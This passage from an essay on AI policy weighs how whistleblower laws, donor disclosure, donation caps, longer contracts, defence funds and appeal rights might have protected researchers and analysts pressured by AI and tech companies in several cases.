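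Whistleblower laws offer independent researchers little protection. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at large AI developers when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It doesn't cover outside analysts. Its list of permitted recipients also leaves out evaluators such as METR, so the law might not have protected the conversations for which Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive also covers contractors, so someone who tests a model under contract might qualify, but an analyst who discovers wrongdoing in public trade records probably wouldn't.

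### Would any of this have changed the three cases?

The Commerce Department staff member would probably have lost the job even with these measures, because few of them cover government officials. A public record of lobbying calls to the department could have shown whether Nvidia raised a conflict of interest or asked for a dismissal. If the request was improper, having to record it might have deterred the company from making it.

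Caps and disclosure would help think-tank analysts who fear Nvidia very little, since the company gives CSIS and CSET so little money. Longer contracts would help more. If a guaranteed three-year contract cut the loss in the earlier example from 100 units to 40, the analyst would break even at a 5 percent risk instead of 2 percent, and she would no longer stay silent because of the rumour she heard at a conference. A complaint log might also have let a reporter check the rumours of attempted firings.

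A defence fund would have helped The Midas Project most, because the group had little money and couldn't buy insurance afterwards. A rule requiring a judge's permission would probably have removed OpenAI's request for Encode's messages about SB 53, or limited it to messages involving Musk. If both groups had published complete donor lists, OpenAI would have had a weaker excuse for asking about funding, though it might still have suspected hidden donors.

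When Anne-Marie Slaughter told Barry Lynn to leave New America two days after his team applauded a fine against Google, he needed a right to appeal to people who didn't raise money from the company. Disclosure probably wouldn't have helped him, because everyone already knew that Google and Eric Schmidt were major donors. A cap on each company's donations might not have helped either, since companies provided only a small share of the think tank's income. Slaughter could still have argued to an appeal panel that Lynn was a bad colleague, and the panel might have agreed. But it could have read her emails about Google and asked her to explain the timing.
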